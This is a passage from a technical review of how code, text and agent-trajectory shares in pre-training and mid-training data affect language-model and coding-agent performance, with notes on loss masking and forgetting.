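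Replacing some code with text and mathematics seems to reduce coding performance only slightly. Moving from pure code to a 70:20:10 mix of code, text and mathematics lowered the two coding scores by 1.5 and 2 points, but raised GSM8K by 41 points and MMLU by 20. Pure code would be the better choice only if a developer gave coding more than about 94% of the weight. Text and mathematics increased together in a 2:1 ratio, so the test can't separate their effects. The lowest share of code tested was 70%, so the best share could be lower. The test included no agent tasks.

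Text and code also overlap in this corpus, which contains tutorials, blogs and documentation that mix the two. Better filtering of those pages raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on two Python tests from 41.6% to 46.8%, roughly as much as the coding scores differed between mixtures.

### Does code teach syntax?

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) tested the claim about syntax in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch, using five random starting points for each mixture. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced text with code, raising the code share from 0 to 90%. In the other, they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added code, up to half of the total.

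They then fine-tuned each model to translate sentences into a formal notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`, which looks much like a tool call. The test sentences combined familiar parts in new ways. For example, a phrase like "on the bed" might describe the eater, though in the training sentences such phrases described only the thing eaten. On these harder cases, the line fitted to the fixed-total runs rises about 15 accuracy points from no code to all code.

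Petty and colleagues found that training on more code made almost no difference to whether a model's output had balanced brackets. The gain came from putting the right argument in the right slot. Balanced brackets are a crude measure of syntax, and fine-tuning had probably taught the notation to every model. Still, the result favours the explanation based on definitions and uses over the one based on syntax.

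The format in which a model writes its actions can matter when the model has had no practice with that format. On WebArena, Xu and colleagues had models write each browser action as a Python function call, then converted the call into the benchmark's own commands. This worked better than asking for the commands directly. A harness designer can get this benefit without changing the pre-training mix.

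The third claim, that code teaches multi-step procedures, is harder to assess. Petty and colleagues found that code helped with adding and multiplying long numbers, and that the benefit grew with the number of digits. With the total amount of training data fixed, accuracy peaked at 40–50% code. Long arithmetic is a kind of procedure, but its steps are known in advance. An agent has to choose each step based on the result of the last one, and none of these tests measures that.

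On a large collection of non-programming tasks, making code a higher share of the pre-training data widened the spread of results and improved the best quarter of them, but the average change was not statistically significant. The researchers say that code tends to help in aggregate, which is slightly stronger than this result supports.

### What text supplies

The clearest contribution of text is knowledge of the world. Researchers at the company Cohere trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, at code shares from 0 to 100%. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, report these changes relative to the model trained without code:

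| Code share | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Roughly level | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The world-knowledge tests consist of factual questions, and a model trained only on code can't learn the answers from its training data. Scores on the reasoning tests drop much later as the share of text shrinks, which suggests that a model can learn much about reasoning in ordinary language from a modest amount of text.

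Lost text is only part of the explanation. In Petty and colleagues' second set of runs, every model had the same 132 billion tokens of text, and extra code still lowered scores on general knowledge and on turning active sentences into passive ones. We would expect this from Dai and Zheng's theory of capacity competition, in which rare coding skills crowd out rare facts in a small model. The loss should be smaller in a larger model, so the percentages in the table, which come from a model with under half a billion parameters, probably overstate it for a model of useful size.

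The order of the training data also matters. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on half code and half text, then continued on a mixture with only 10% code. It beat a text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and 4.1% on world knowledge. A model that stayed on half code throughout was much better at programming but considerably worse at world knowledge. The same trade-off appeared when they repeated the runs with 2.8 billion parameters. A developer can therefore get some of code's benefit for reasoning early on and add facts later, but the model will be worse at programming than if it had stayed on half code.

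### How much code helps?

Reasoning peaked at 25% code in the Cohere runs, but that figure is rough because the nearest other shares tested were 0% and 50%, the gain was small, and there was only one model per share.

Using a different method, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) suggest a lower range in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, 15–25% code, as a balance between coding and language tasks. They recorded the size, design and training data of 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Where developers had not published the composition of their corpus, the researchers estimated it by sampling text from the model and sorting it by type. They then trained decision trees to predict benchmark scores from these features and looked at how much each feature changed the prediction. Above 20–25% code, predicted HumanEval scores rose and predicted scores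 on language tasks fell.

That range is a compromise between coding and language tasks, although one passage in the paper describes it as the best amount of code for reasoning. For language tasks alone, the researchers put the best share of code at about 8%. This does not contradict the Cohere result, because the Cohere team tested no shares between 0 and 25%.

This analysis is observational because Liu and colleagues did not choose the mixtures, so the code share can vary along with other choices the developers made. Aryabumi and colleagues note that code made up 4.5% of the Llama 2 mixture and 17% of the Llama 3 mixture, but Meta changed many other things between the two. A regression can separate the effect of code only from the changes it includes as features. This one accounts for size and token count, but careful filtering of web pages is much harder to quantify. Developers also tend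 not to release bad models. Models in one family often share a corpus, so the 92 models represent fewer than 92 independent choices of mixture.

The predictions are also imprecise. Their average error on HumanEval was 6.9 points, compared with 8.1 points for a predictor that used only size and token count. The difference in score between a 15% and a 25% share of code could easily be smaller than that error.

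An observational study can cover models too large to train repeatedly just to test a ratio, and it does not depend on one team's methods. A controlled run changes only the mixture, so it can show that the mixture caused the difference, but the model is usually too small to be of much use. The sensible way to combine them is to use the regression to choose a range of mixtures, then test that range in controlled runs. Liu and colleagues did this with models of 460 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, and the results largely agreed with the predictions. However, those runs were short, and the researchers judged them by loss because the models were too weak for accuracy to be informative.

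### Code in mid-training

A developer who starts from a finished base model faces a slightly different problem, since the model already knows a lot of ordinary language. The start-up Guide Labs compared four mid-training mixtures for Steerling-8B, which had seen 1.2 trillion tokens in pre-training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ran each mixture for 10 billion tokens:

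| Mixture | Code share | Maths share | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | – | – | 29.8 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 32.1 |
| Math-heavy | 0% | 50% | 37.6 | 44.1 | 3.7 | 37.9 |
| Balanced | 0% | 21% | 41.6 | 32.8 | 3.7 | 37.1 |
| Code-augmented | 10% | 20% | 41.6 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 37.6 |
| Code only | 100% | 0% | 30.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 30.1 |

Training on code alone lowered the model's average score. The other three mixtures raised it, and the math-heavy one raised it most. The team chose the code-augmented mixture because it was the only one that improved the model's scores on all seven tests.

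The evidence about code is very thin. The model solved 8 of HumanEval's 164 problems before mid-training and between 6 and 10 afterwards. All scores on MBPP, the other programming test, were below 2%. The balanced and code-augmented mixtures have identical scores to three decimal places on three tests, despite different data. That is suspicious because scores for the same math-heavy recipe differ by up to one point between two of the paper's tables, so one row may contain copied numbers.

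For the final run, which lasted 150 billion tokens, the team doubled the share of code to 20.5% and roughly halved mathematics to 10.7%. The MBPP score rose from 0.4% to 11.0%, compared with 1.2% in the short code-augmented test. A run with one billion tokens of code was evidently too short to show what code could do. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words in a block of text instead of writing strictly from left to right, so its results may not carry over exactly to ordinary models.

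Aryabumi and colleagues have firmer evidence that a modest share of code helps late in training. They ended pre-training with 40 billion tokens of high-quality text, mathematics and instructions, once with 20% code and once without any. With code, this stage improved reasoning by 3.6%, world knowledge by 10.1% and programming by 20%. Without code, it improved only world knowledge, by 3.1%.

The quality of the code can matter more than the amount. In an all-code run, the same team replaced a tenth of the code with machine-written Python problems that had passed formal checks, and programming scores rose by 45% and reasoning scores by 9%. Notebooks, forum threads and issue reports also improved reasoning but slightly lowered programming scores.

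### Code before reinforcement learning

The measurements so far were of models before RL, the stage where many current agents get much of their skill. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the model for the agent in its code editor. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. It continued the model's pre-training on mostly code, then did a short round of SFT and a long stretch of RL. In Cursor's own harness, the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 47.3 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.7 for Composer 2. That gain combines all the stages, so we can't tell from it how much the code contributed.

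A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of pre-training. The team gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model different amounts of the same continual pre-training, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, then put each through the same small round of SFT and the same RL run. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's own codebase earned higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps.

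This is useful evidence that the benefit of code-heavy pre-training persists after RL, at least for a coding agent. But it comes from only three models, which would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The reward after a fixed number of steps might also reflect a head start that a longer run would erase. Most importantly, the experiment varies the amount of training but not the mixture, and Cursor does not state what share of the mixture was code, so we can't tell whether more text would have helped or hurt.

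### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare agent performance across different ratios of code to text. Xu and colleagues varied the ratio and measured agents, but they published agent scores only for 10:1. In their work on scaling laws for code, Luo and colleagues measured only the loss on code.

The nearest miss is Infosys AI Research's *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which describes a coding model with 2.5 billion parameters. The team compared three mixtures of code, text and mathematics in continual pre-training:

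| Code : text : maths | HumanEval | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 92.7 : 4.9 : 2.4 | 18.3% | 12.4% |
| 78 : 12 : 10 | 17.7% | 17.5% |
| 75.8 : 12.1 : 12.1 | 17.1% | 14.9% |

On HumanEval the three models solved 30, 29 and 28 problems, which is no real difference. The middle mixture was clearly better at predicting a program's output, and the team chose it. The team also measured function calling on BFCL, but only while varying the fine-tuning data, which changed scores a great deal. Running BFCL on the three pre-training mixtures as well, after identical fine-tuning, would have been a small version of the missing experiment.

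A fuller experiment would hold agent data at a third of the mixture and vary the rest in five steps, from all text to all code. Each model would get the same fine-tuning, then take a function-calling test and an interactive one such as ALFWorld. The results might well differ between the two tests, since filling in arguments seems like a skill that code improves, while finding a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen depends more on knowing where people keep mugs. The experiment should also start from a trained base model, as Hephaestus did.

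## How large should the share of agent data be?

Hephaestus put the share of agent data at 36%. In October 2026, Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA published a mid-training recipe for coding agents that puts it at 10%. The recipe is unusually well documented. They list every source with its token count and trained one model both with and without the agent data. Their experiments show fairly clearly that some trajectories are better than none, but not that 10% is the right share. Much of the gap between 10% and 36% comes from differences in what each team counted as agent data.

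### The NVIDIA blend

Most of the blend is natural data, meaning records that software developers left behind as they worked. The largest part is pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and the issues (bug reports and feature requests) that prompted them. The last column shows how many times a 500-billion-token run goes through each source.

| Source | Share of the blend | Distinct tokens | Passes |
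|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | 216.9 billion | 0.95 |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% | 104.1 billion | 0.97 |
| Replay of pre-training data | 20.0% | About 2 trillion | 0.05 |
| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | 39.4 billion | 1.28 |
| Long documents | 5.0% | 67.4 billion | 0.37 |
| Code changes (diffs) | 3.0% | 16.0 billion | 0.95 |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6.5 billion | 0.95 |

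The researchers collected 12.1 million merged pull requests from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars. Each example begins with the project's file tree and some of its code, and the model must then reproduce the developers' change. The same pull requests come to between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens, depending on how much surrounding code the researchers choose to include, so a source's share in tokens depends partly on how its examples are built.

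The researchers kept only repositories in which at least 20% of the code files import another file (10% for Ruby), and they put connected files next to each other. An agent often has to use a function defined far from where it is working, and unrelated scripts give a model no practice at that. The diffs cover edits that span several files and successive versions of single files. The logs come from supercomputers and automated software builds, and the researchers included them because agents read a lot of error output.

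The trajectories record more than a million runs on about 500,000 distinct tasks, with 30 million tool calls in all. NVIDIA kept its best trajectories for SFT and used the rest, including runs by older models, for mid-training. In an early snapshot, 17% of the trajectories had a single model turn and 14% had more than fifty.

A 500-billion-token run goes through the pull requests, repositories, diffs and logs almost exactly once each, so their shares reflect how much of each the researchers had. They report no agent scores for mixes with a different ratio of repositories to pull requests. In contrast, the researchers deliberately capped trajectories at 10%.

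### With and without trajectories

Singhal and colleagues tested the blend on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion of them for each token. They mid-trained one copy on 100 billion tokens of the full blend and another on 100 billion tokens of the blend without trajectories. A third copy got no mid-training. All three then got the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. The scores are the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. SWE-bench Multilingual is a version of SWE-bench with issues from several programming languages.

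| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Blend without trajectories | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Full blend | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified, natural data alone added 0.8 points. The trajectories, which made up a tenth of the tokens, added another 3.0 points, about four fifths of the total gain.

The researchers caution that each comparison is a single run and that differences of one or two points may be chance. By that standard, the gains from natural data alone on the two SWE-bench tests may be chance, and the gains from trajectories are only just large enough to take seriously. On SWE-bench Verified, 3.0 points is 15 tasks out of 500. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the 6.6-point gap is about six tasks.

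Natural data looks better on a more lenient measure, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. On this measure, the SWE-bench Verified scores were 69.8 with no mid-training, 72.6 with mid-training without trajectories and 73.2 with the full blend, so natural data accounts for most of the gain. Natural data may have widened the range of problems the model could solve, while the trajectories made it solve them more reliably. The Multilingual scores don't fit that explanation, because the model without trajectories scored 72.7, the same as the one with no mid-training, and the full blend reached 74.0.

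The gain from trajectories in mid-training also depended on how much SFT followed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they raised the score by 8.4 points after a shorter SFT of 33 billion tokens, but by 2.5 after the full SFT. The SFT data also consists of trajectories, so more of it may partly substitute for those in mid-training. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the gain rose from 1.8 points after the shorter SFT to 3.0 after the full SFT.

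The experiment's main limitation is that it tested only two shares of agent data, 0% and 10%, so we can't tell which share gives the highest score. At 25% or 50%, the score might have kept rising, or it might have dropped below 60.

### More tokens and a larger model

NVIDIA's scaling run lengthened training while keeping the blend fixed. It started from a version of the same model that could already handle long contexts, and each checkpoint then went through the same full SFT. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software tasks.

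| Mid-training tokens | Of which trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 32.0 | 22.6 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 64.1 | 57.4 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| 200 billion | 20 billion | 64.3 | 59.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| 300 billion | 30 billion | 63.5 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| 500 billion | 50 billion | 64.5 | 62.8 | 35.5 | 23.6 |

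Most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified and Pro came in the first 100 billion tokens, and scores there barely rose over the next 400 billion. Multilingual scores rose throughout the run. A developer who cared only about Python, the language of SWE-bench Verified, could have stopped at 100 billion tokens.

With longer mid-training, the agent also ran out of context less often. On SWE-bench Pro, 91 of 2,193 attempts failed for this reason without mid-training, but only 13 did after 500 billion tokens of it. Because every data source grew in the same proportion, the run doesn't show whether the later gains came from more trajectories or more natural data.

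Results on a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, were mixed. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The researchers mid-trained it on 280 billion tokens of the same blend. After full SFT, its score on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks written from scratch, rose from 11.7 to 15.7. SWE-bench Verified rose from 72.9 to 74.3, and BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 61.8 to 64.8. But SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 69.0 to 67.9, and SWE-bench Pro fell from 53.9 to 51.8.

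Singhal and colleagues don't read the two drops as a consistent effect, because after the shorter SFT both scores matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's. That interpretation is reasonable but slightly favours the recipe. They put the variation between runs at about 1 point on SWE-bench Pro and about 2 on DeepSWE, so the loss on Pro is as large relative to that variation as the gain on DeepSWE that they emphasise.

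The results also can't show whether a larger model needs a different mix, because the Super runs were shorter, used a learning rate five times lower, and included no version without trajectories. The best mix can change with model size, so the 10% share may only suit a small model.

### Why stop at 15%?

NVIDIA set its limit of 10–15% because it worried that too much SFT-like data weakens later RL. Its researchers saw this after very long SFT in their own training, and a mid-training blend made mostly of trajectories would in effect be a much longer SFT.

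Alibaba's Qwen team similarly worries that heavy use of synthetic data would improve performance on targeted tasks but make a model over-specialised, less varied in its responses and less able to adapt during fine-tuning. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose mid-training data is mostly natural, with only as much synthetic data as the model needs to handle common user tasks reliably.

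The argument is sensible, but it extends a finding about SFT to mid-training, where NVIDIA did not test it. Testing it would require mid-training a model on, say, 40% trajectories and then putting it through RL. The one RL experiment compared the 10% blend with no mid-training, over 20 training steps and with a single seed. The mid-trained model led by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified at the start and by 2.6 at the end. The experiment tested no share above 10%, so it doesn't show where the ceiling should be.

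NVIDIA's ablation suggests using more trajectories, since they produced most of the gain. The researchers plan to scale up this data and have expanded their pool to about 90 billion tokens. One full pass through that pool would be 18% of a 500-billion-token run, which is over their own limit. They could instead hold the share at 10% and use the larger pool for variety, but then the model would see just over half of it.

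### What other developers chose

The clearest counter-example to a 15% ceiling comes from another part of Alibaba's Qwen team. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mid-trained a model on trajectories alone. They first turned GitHub pull requests into 807,693 software tasks, each with a script that checks whether a fix works. They then had an existing Qwen coding model attempt the tasks in five harnesses and kept 500,000 successful runs, which totalled 30 billion tokens, or about 60,000 per run.

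During mid-training, their 80-billion-parameter model's score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual. So a 100% share of agent data can work, at least for a short stage. No run tested a mix with natural data, which might have done better still. The starting score of 50.3% also suggests that the model could already work as an agent. Although Chen and colleagues report successful RL, the RL curve they plot belongs to a different model, so NVIDIA's worry remains untested.

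The two recipes differ less in their absolute amounts of agent data than in their percentages. NVIDIA's 500-billion-token run contained 50 billion tokens of trajectories, more than the entire SWE-Universe corpus.

Two recipes for the same base model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, fall in between. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained on about 150 billion tokens. About 50 billion came from pull requests cut into separate steps, such as finding the faulty file and writing the edit. Another 20 billion were curated packs of commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. They also used 20 billion tokens of synthetic text with reasoning and agent-like interaction, which they trained on four times, so it made up 22% of the distinct tokens but 53% of the tokens the model trained on. Scores rose as the training data grew from 50 to 100 to 150 billion tokens,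 but the paper does not report scores for other mixtures.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a corpus of less than half that size, 73.1 billion tokens. Most of it, 68.6 billion, consists of pull requests restructured to follow the steps of a developer's work. Each example gives the issue, then the relevant files, a summary written by a language model, and finally the edits in order. The other 4.5 billion tokens are real runs in which GLM-4.6 worked on tasks in live environments. The team started with 3.1 billion tokens of these runs and repeated the successful ones three times. They also kept the failed runs, since these show how an agent encounters errors.

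The daVinci-Dev team added its ingredients one by one to models of two sizes and gave all of them the same SFT. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Mid-training data | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Python pull requests and real runs | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All pull requests | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| All pull requests and real runs | 56.1 | 58.5 |

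Adding the real runs raised the score in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The team concludes that the scale and variety of the pull requests matter most, whereas NVIDIA concludes that trajectories are essential. The results conflict less than these conclusions do. On average, 4.5 billion tokens of real runs added 1.1 points, and 26.7 billion tokens of pull requests in many languages added 1.5. Per token, the real runs raised the score about four times as much, but the team had few of them.

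The gain from trajectories was smaller here than NVIDIA's 3.0 points, and SFT is the likely reason. The daVinci-Dev team fine-tuned every model on the successful real runs, five times over, so even the model without mid-training had learned from them. NVIDIA used different trajectories for the two stages. The choice of SFT data also mattered a good deal for mid-training on pull requests. It raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 8.4 points, from 38.0 to 46.4, when the team fine-tuned on a much smaller public set of trajectories, but by only 1.6 points after the stronger SFT. A developer therefore can't settle the share of agent data in mid-training without knowing how much agent data later training will use.

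The largest recipes are also the least open. According to Singhal and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Next mid-trained on trillions of tokens, including 600 billion of repository-level data in 370 programming languages. Its recipe suggests combining pull requests with trajectories but doesn't specify exactly how. By their summary, *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training. About 160 billion of those, or 10%, are software-engineering data built from 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. The corresponding share in the NVIDIA blend is 40.8%, and NVIDIA's 10% figure measures something different.

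The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the start-up Reflection, gives shares by subject. In a first stage of 850 billion tokens, 45% was for coding skills, 30% for science and mathematics, 15% for general knowledge and 10% for replay. The coding part included terminal use and multi-step work in repositories, but the report does not give a separate share for trajectories. To choose data sources, the team ran small tests with half the data from a new source and half from the existing mixture. Such a test can show that a source is useful or harmful, but not whether its share should be 5% or 30%.

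| Recipe | Mid-training tokens | Main kinds of data | Share of agent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues | Up to 500 billion | Pull requests, repositories, replay, trajectories | 10% trajectories |
| *daVinci-Dev* | 73.1 billion | Rebuilt pull requests, real runs | 6% real runs |
| SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues | 30 billion | Successful real runs | 100% trajectories |
| Kimi-Dev, Yang and colleagues | About 150 billion | Pull requests, commits, synthetic text | 53% synthetic reasoning and agent-like text |
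| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Trillions | Mostly natural data, some synthetic | Not disclosed |
| *GLM-5* | About 1.55 trillion | Includes 160 billion tokens from issues and pull requests | Not disclosed |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 950 billion in two stages | Coding, science, general knowledge, long documents | Not disclosed |
| MidTool, Jiang and colleagues | 20.3 billion | Web pages, PDFs, code, synthetic text, trajectories | 9% trajectories from real tools or recorded runs |

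### What counts as agent data?

The figures in the last column of that table are not directly comparable, and the MidTool corpus shows how much the definition of agent data matters. Trajectories from real tools and recorded runs make up 1.8 billion of its 20.3 billion tokens, or 9%. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model write training examples based on the web pages, PDFs and code they had collected. These examples add 4.1, 2.1 and 1.5 billion tokens respectively, and counting them brings agent data to 9.5 billion tokens, or 47%.

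Much of the added text isn't trajectories. About four in five of the web pages that got synthetic text got only question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about which parameter a command needs. Nearly all the rest also got a multi-step trajectory. About 24% of the samples contain a real or synthetic trajectory, but this is a share of documents, so it isn't comparable with the token shares.

The definition could be wider still. The Hephaestus team counted documentation as agent data, and the MidTool team filtered its web pages and PDFs to favour technical documentation. If these count as agent data, it makes up 74% of the corpus's 20.3 billion tokens, even with none of the code counted. On the two narrower definitions, the share is 9% or 47%.

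Under the narrow definition, which counts trajectories, agent data made up less than 2% of the mixture that Hephaestus recommends. Most of Hephaestus's 36% was retrieved web text. The trajectories were in the seed data, which was only about a tenth of the 36% and more than half code snippets. The second training stage used the seed data, which raised the model's total exposure to trajectories. Trajectories make up at least five times as large a share of NVIDIA's mixture, with its 10% agent data, as of the Hephaestus mixture.

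NVIDIA is also ahead under Hephaestus's wide definition of agent data, since a pull request with its issue, discussion and successive edits arguably describes steps towards a goal. daVinci-Dev goes further and calls its rebuilt pull requests a type of trajectory, which would make its corpus 100% agent data. If NVIDIA's pull requests and diffs also count as agent data, its agent share is 54%. If they count as code, which is just as fair, its blend is about 65% code and 10% agent data. The recipes for coding agents don't divide cleanly into agent data, code and text, so it's hard to say whether they support or contradict an equal split.

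The similar shares of 10%, 9% and 6% may reflect the cost of generating trajectories from real runs rather than a consensus on the best share. The daVinci-Dev figure rises to 9.7% if you count only the second of its two mid-training stages, where the team used these trajectories. The MidTool and daVinci-Dev teams had only 1.8 and 3.1 billion tokens of them, so a much bigger share would have meant repeating them many times or shrinking the corpus. The SWE-Universe team, which had the infrastructure to generate 30 billion tokens, used only trajectories.

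### Masked tokens change the ratio

Mixture shares are measured in tokens the model reads, but loss masking excludes some of those tokens from the training loss. NVIDIA masks the tool responses in its trajectories and trains only on the model's own turns.

Suppose the model's own turns make up 30% of a typical trajectory, an invented but plausible figure, and only those turns count towards the loss. In a blend with a 10% trajectory share, 10 of every 100 tokens come from trajectories, and 3 of those 10 count. If the other 90 tokens all count, trajectories make up 3 of 93 trained tokens, or about 3%. The developer would have to raise the trajectory share of the blend to 27% for trajectories to make up a tenth of the trained tokens. With a 36% share of the blend, they would make up 14%.

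The daVinci-Dev team applies no mask in mid-training, so real runs make up 6% of the trained tokens as well as 6% of the data. On the assumption above, that is about twice NVIDIA's share of trained tokens, although NVIDIA's headline figure is higher. NVIDIA also masks file headers, commit identifiers and much of the repeated context in its diffs, so only about 60% of the diff tokens count towards the loss.

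The case for training on tool responses is that the model can also learn from the code and ordinary language in them. Chen and colleagues left out the mask for this reason, intending the model to become a "coding world model", one that can predict how an environment will react to an action. For example, an agent might change how an invoice program applies a discount. To predict that the test run will print `1 failed: test_discount`, it has to work out what its edit did to the program. An agent that can do this may catch the mistake before running the test.

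The case against training a model to predict tool output is that most of this output teaches it little. Singhal and colleagues point to long file dumps, test logs and error traces, and suggest that learning to predict them takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. A model gains nothing from guessing the names in a directory it has never seen or the exact time a test took.

NVIDIA is the only one of these teams to report a direct comparison. It mid-trained two copies of the smaller Nemotron model for 100 billion tokens each, one with tool responses included in the loss and one with them masked, then gave both the same SFT. The copy trained on tool responses solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the masked copy solved 37.8%. With three attempts allowed, the scores were 41.6% and 53.0%. These scores are far below those in NVIDIA's other experiments because this test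 used an earlier version of the SFT recipe.

A ten-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. It is also somewhat strange, because all of mid-training added only 3.8 points in the main experiment. If mid-training added about as much under the earlier SFT recipe, the unmasked model would have scored higher without it. Yet the SWE-Universe model improved by more than ten points without a mask, and the unmasked real runs in daVinci-Dev helped slightly in every comparison.

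These results don't strictly conflict, because neither of the other teams trained a masked version to compare with, and their models might have improved more with a mask. The data also differed. Chen and colleagues kept only successful runs that had passed a further quality filter, while NVIDIA's mid-training used the trajectories left over after the best had gone to SFT. NVIDIA also started this test from a model pre-trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, which would have made long file dumps quite new to it. NVIDIA's researchers say only that training on tool responses "did not work out of the box", so a modified version might still work.

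For now, a developer copying one of these recipes should copy its masking as well as its percentages. NVIDIA's evidence favours masking, but NVIDIA tested only the two extremes, counting tool responses fully or not at all. The weight mₜ in the loss formula could also be set between 0 and 1, for example at a fifth for tool responses. Or the mask could exclude directory listings and timestamps but keep test results, the tool responses that the world-model argument is about.

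## What happens to general abilities when specialist data is added?

Hephaestus kept most of its general ability through continual pre-training on a mixture that contained a lot of text and code. A model that gets only specialist data loses far more of it. In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text, then continued its training on mathematics alone. Its average on four mathematics tests rose from 8.9 to 32.8, while its average on eight general tests fell from 52.8 to 41.4. Its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test where guessing gives 25, fell from 64.5 to 37.0.

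Researchers call this loss of general ability forgetting. Each training step changes the parameters to lower the loss on the current batch of text, and old and new skills share the same parameters. If the batch contains only mathematics, a step can make the model worse at everyday English without increasing the loss on that batch. According to *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), when no old data is mixed into training, forgetting depends mainly on how well the model has learned the new data, and neither early stopping nor training fewer of the parameters avoids it.

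Replay puts a price on the damage. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the loss with a replay share p as:

L = (1 − p)·L_new + p·L_old

When a fraction p of the training tokens is replayed general data, the training objective penalizes any increase in loss on that data in proportion to p. But each replayed token takes the place of a specialist one, so developers want to know how small p can be.

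### The stability gap

Even with replay, old skills often drop at first and recover later. This pattern, called the stability gap, led the Hephaestus team to train in two stages. Researchers first saw it in image classifiers, and *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) notes that it also appears in methods that use replay.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, found that language models can get temporarily worse when they start training on specialist data. They trained the 3-billion-parameter OpenLlama on the 50 billion tokens of a web corpus that most resembled medical writing, and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average score on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting value. Its loss on encyclopedia articles about medical terms fell steadily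 over the same period, so the model was learning medicine even while its test scores dropped.

Guo and colleagues borrow their explanation from the earlier work on images. The gradient has two parts, one from learning the new data and one from preserving old skills. At the end of pre-training, the loss on old data is about as low as it will get, so small parameter changes barely affect it and the preserving part is close to zero. The part from the new data is large, so the parameters drift until the old loss has risen enough for its gradient to counteract the drift, and only then do the old skills recover. This also explains why replay can't prevent the first drop, since replayed text adds little to the gradient until the old loss has risen.

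They support this with the same V-shaped curve on common-sense tests, which have nothing to do with medicine. The size of the medical drop is harder to interpret. Before any medical training, the model scored 25 to 26% on three of the four medical tests, about what guessing would give with four options. Those scores couldn't fall much further, so most of the drop probably came from the fourth test, PubMedQA, where the model began at 68%.

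The researchers then tried to shrink the gap by training repeatedly on the best tenth of the medical data and by changing what they replayed:

| Continual pre-training | Tokens | Medical average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.2 |
| All the medical data | 50 billion | 37.4 |
| All the medical data, with 10% replay of web pages | 50 billion | 37.5 |
| Best tenth, repeated, with 10% replay of web pages | 20 billion | 38.5 |
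| Best tenth, repeated, in the proportions of the original corpus | 20 billion | 40.7 |

The last row uses the original pre-training mixture, but with its web pages, 82% of the total, replaced by medical text and the other 18% unchanged. The paper attributes the gain to matching the original proportions. This is plausible, because the medical data itself came from the web and replaying more web pages adds little that is missing. But the replay share also rose from 10% to 18%, which could explain some of the gain.

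This remedy requires knowing the original mixture. When Guo and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B, whose corpus Meta has not published, the average medical score dropped slightly. They suspect the unknown mixture was the reason. Hephaestus started from the same model, so its text and code data could only be substitutes for Meta's.

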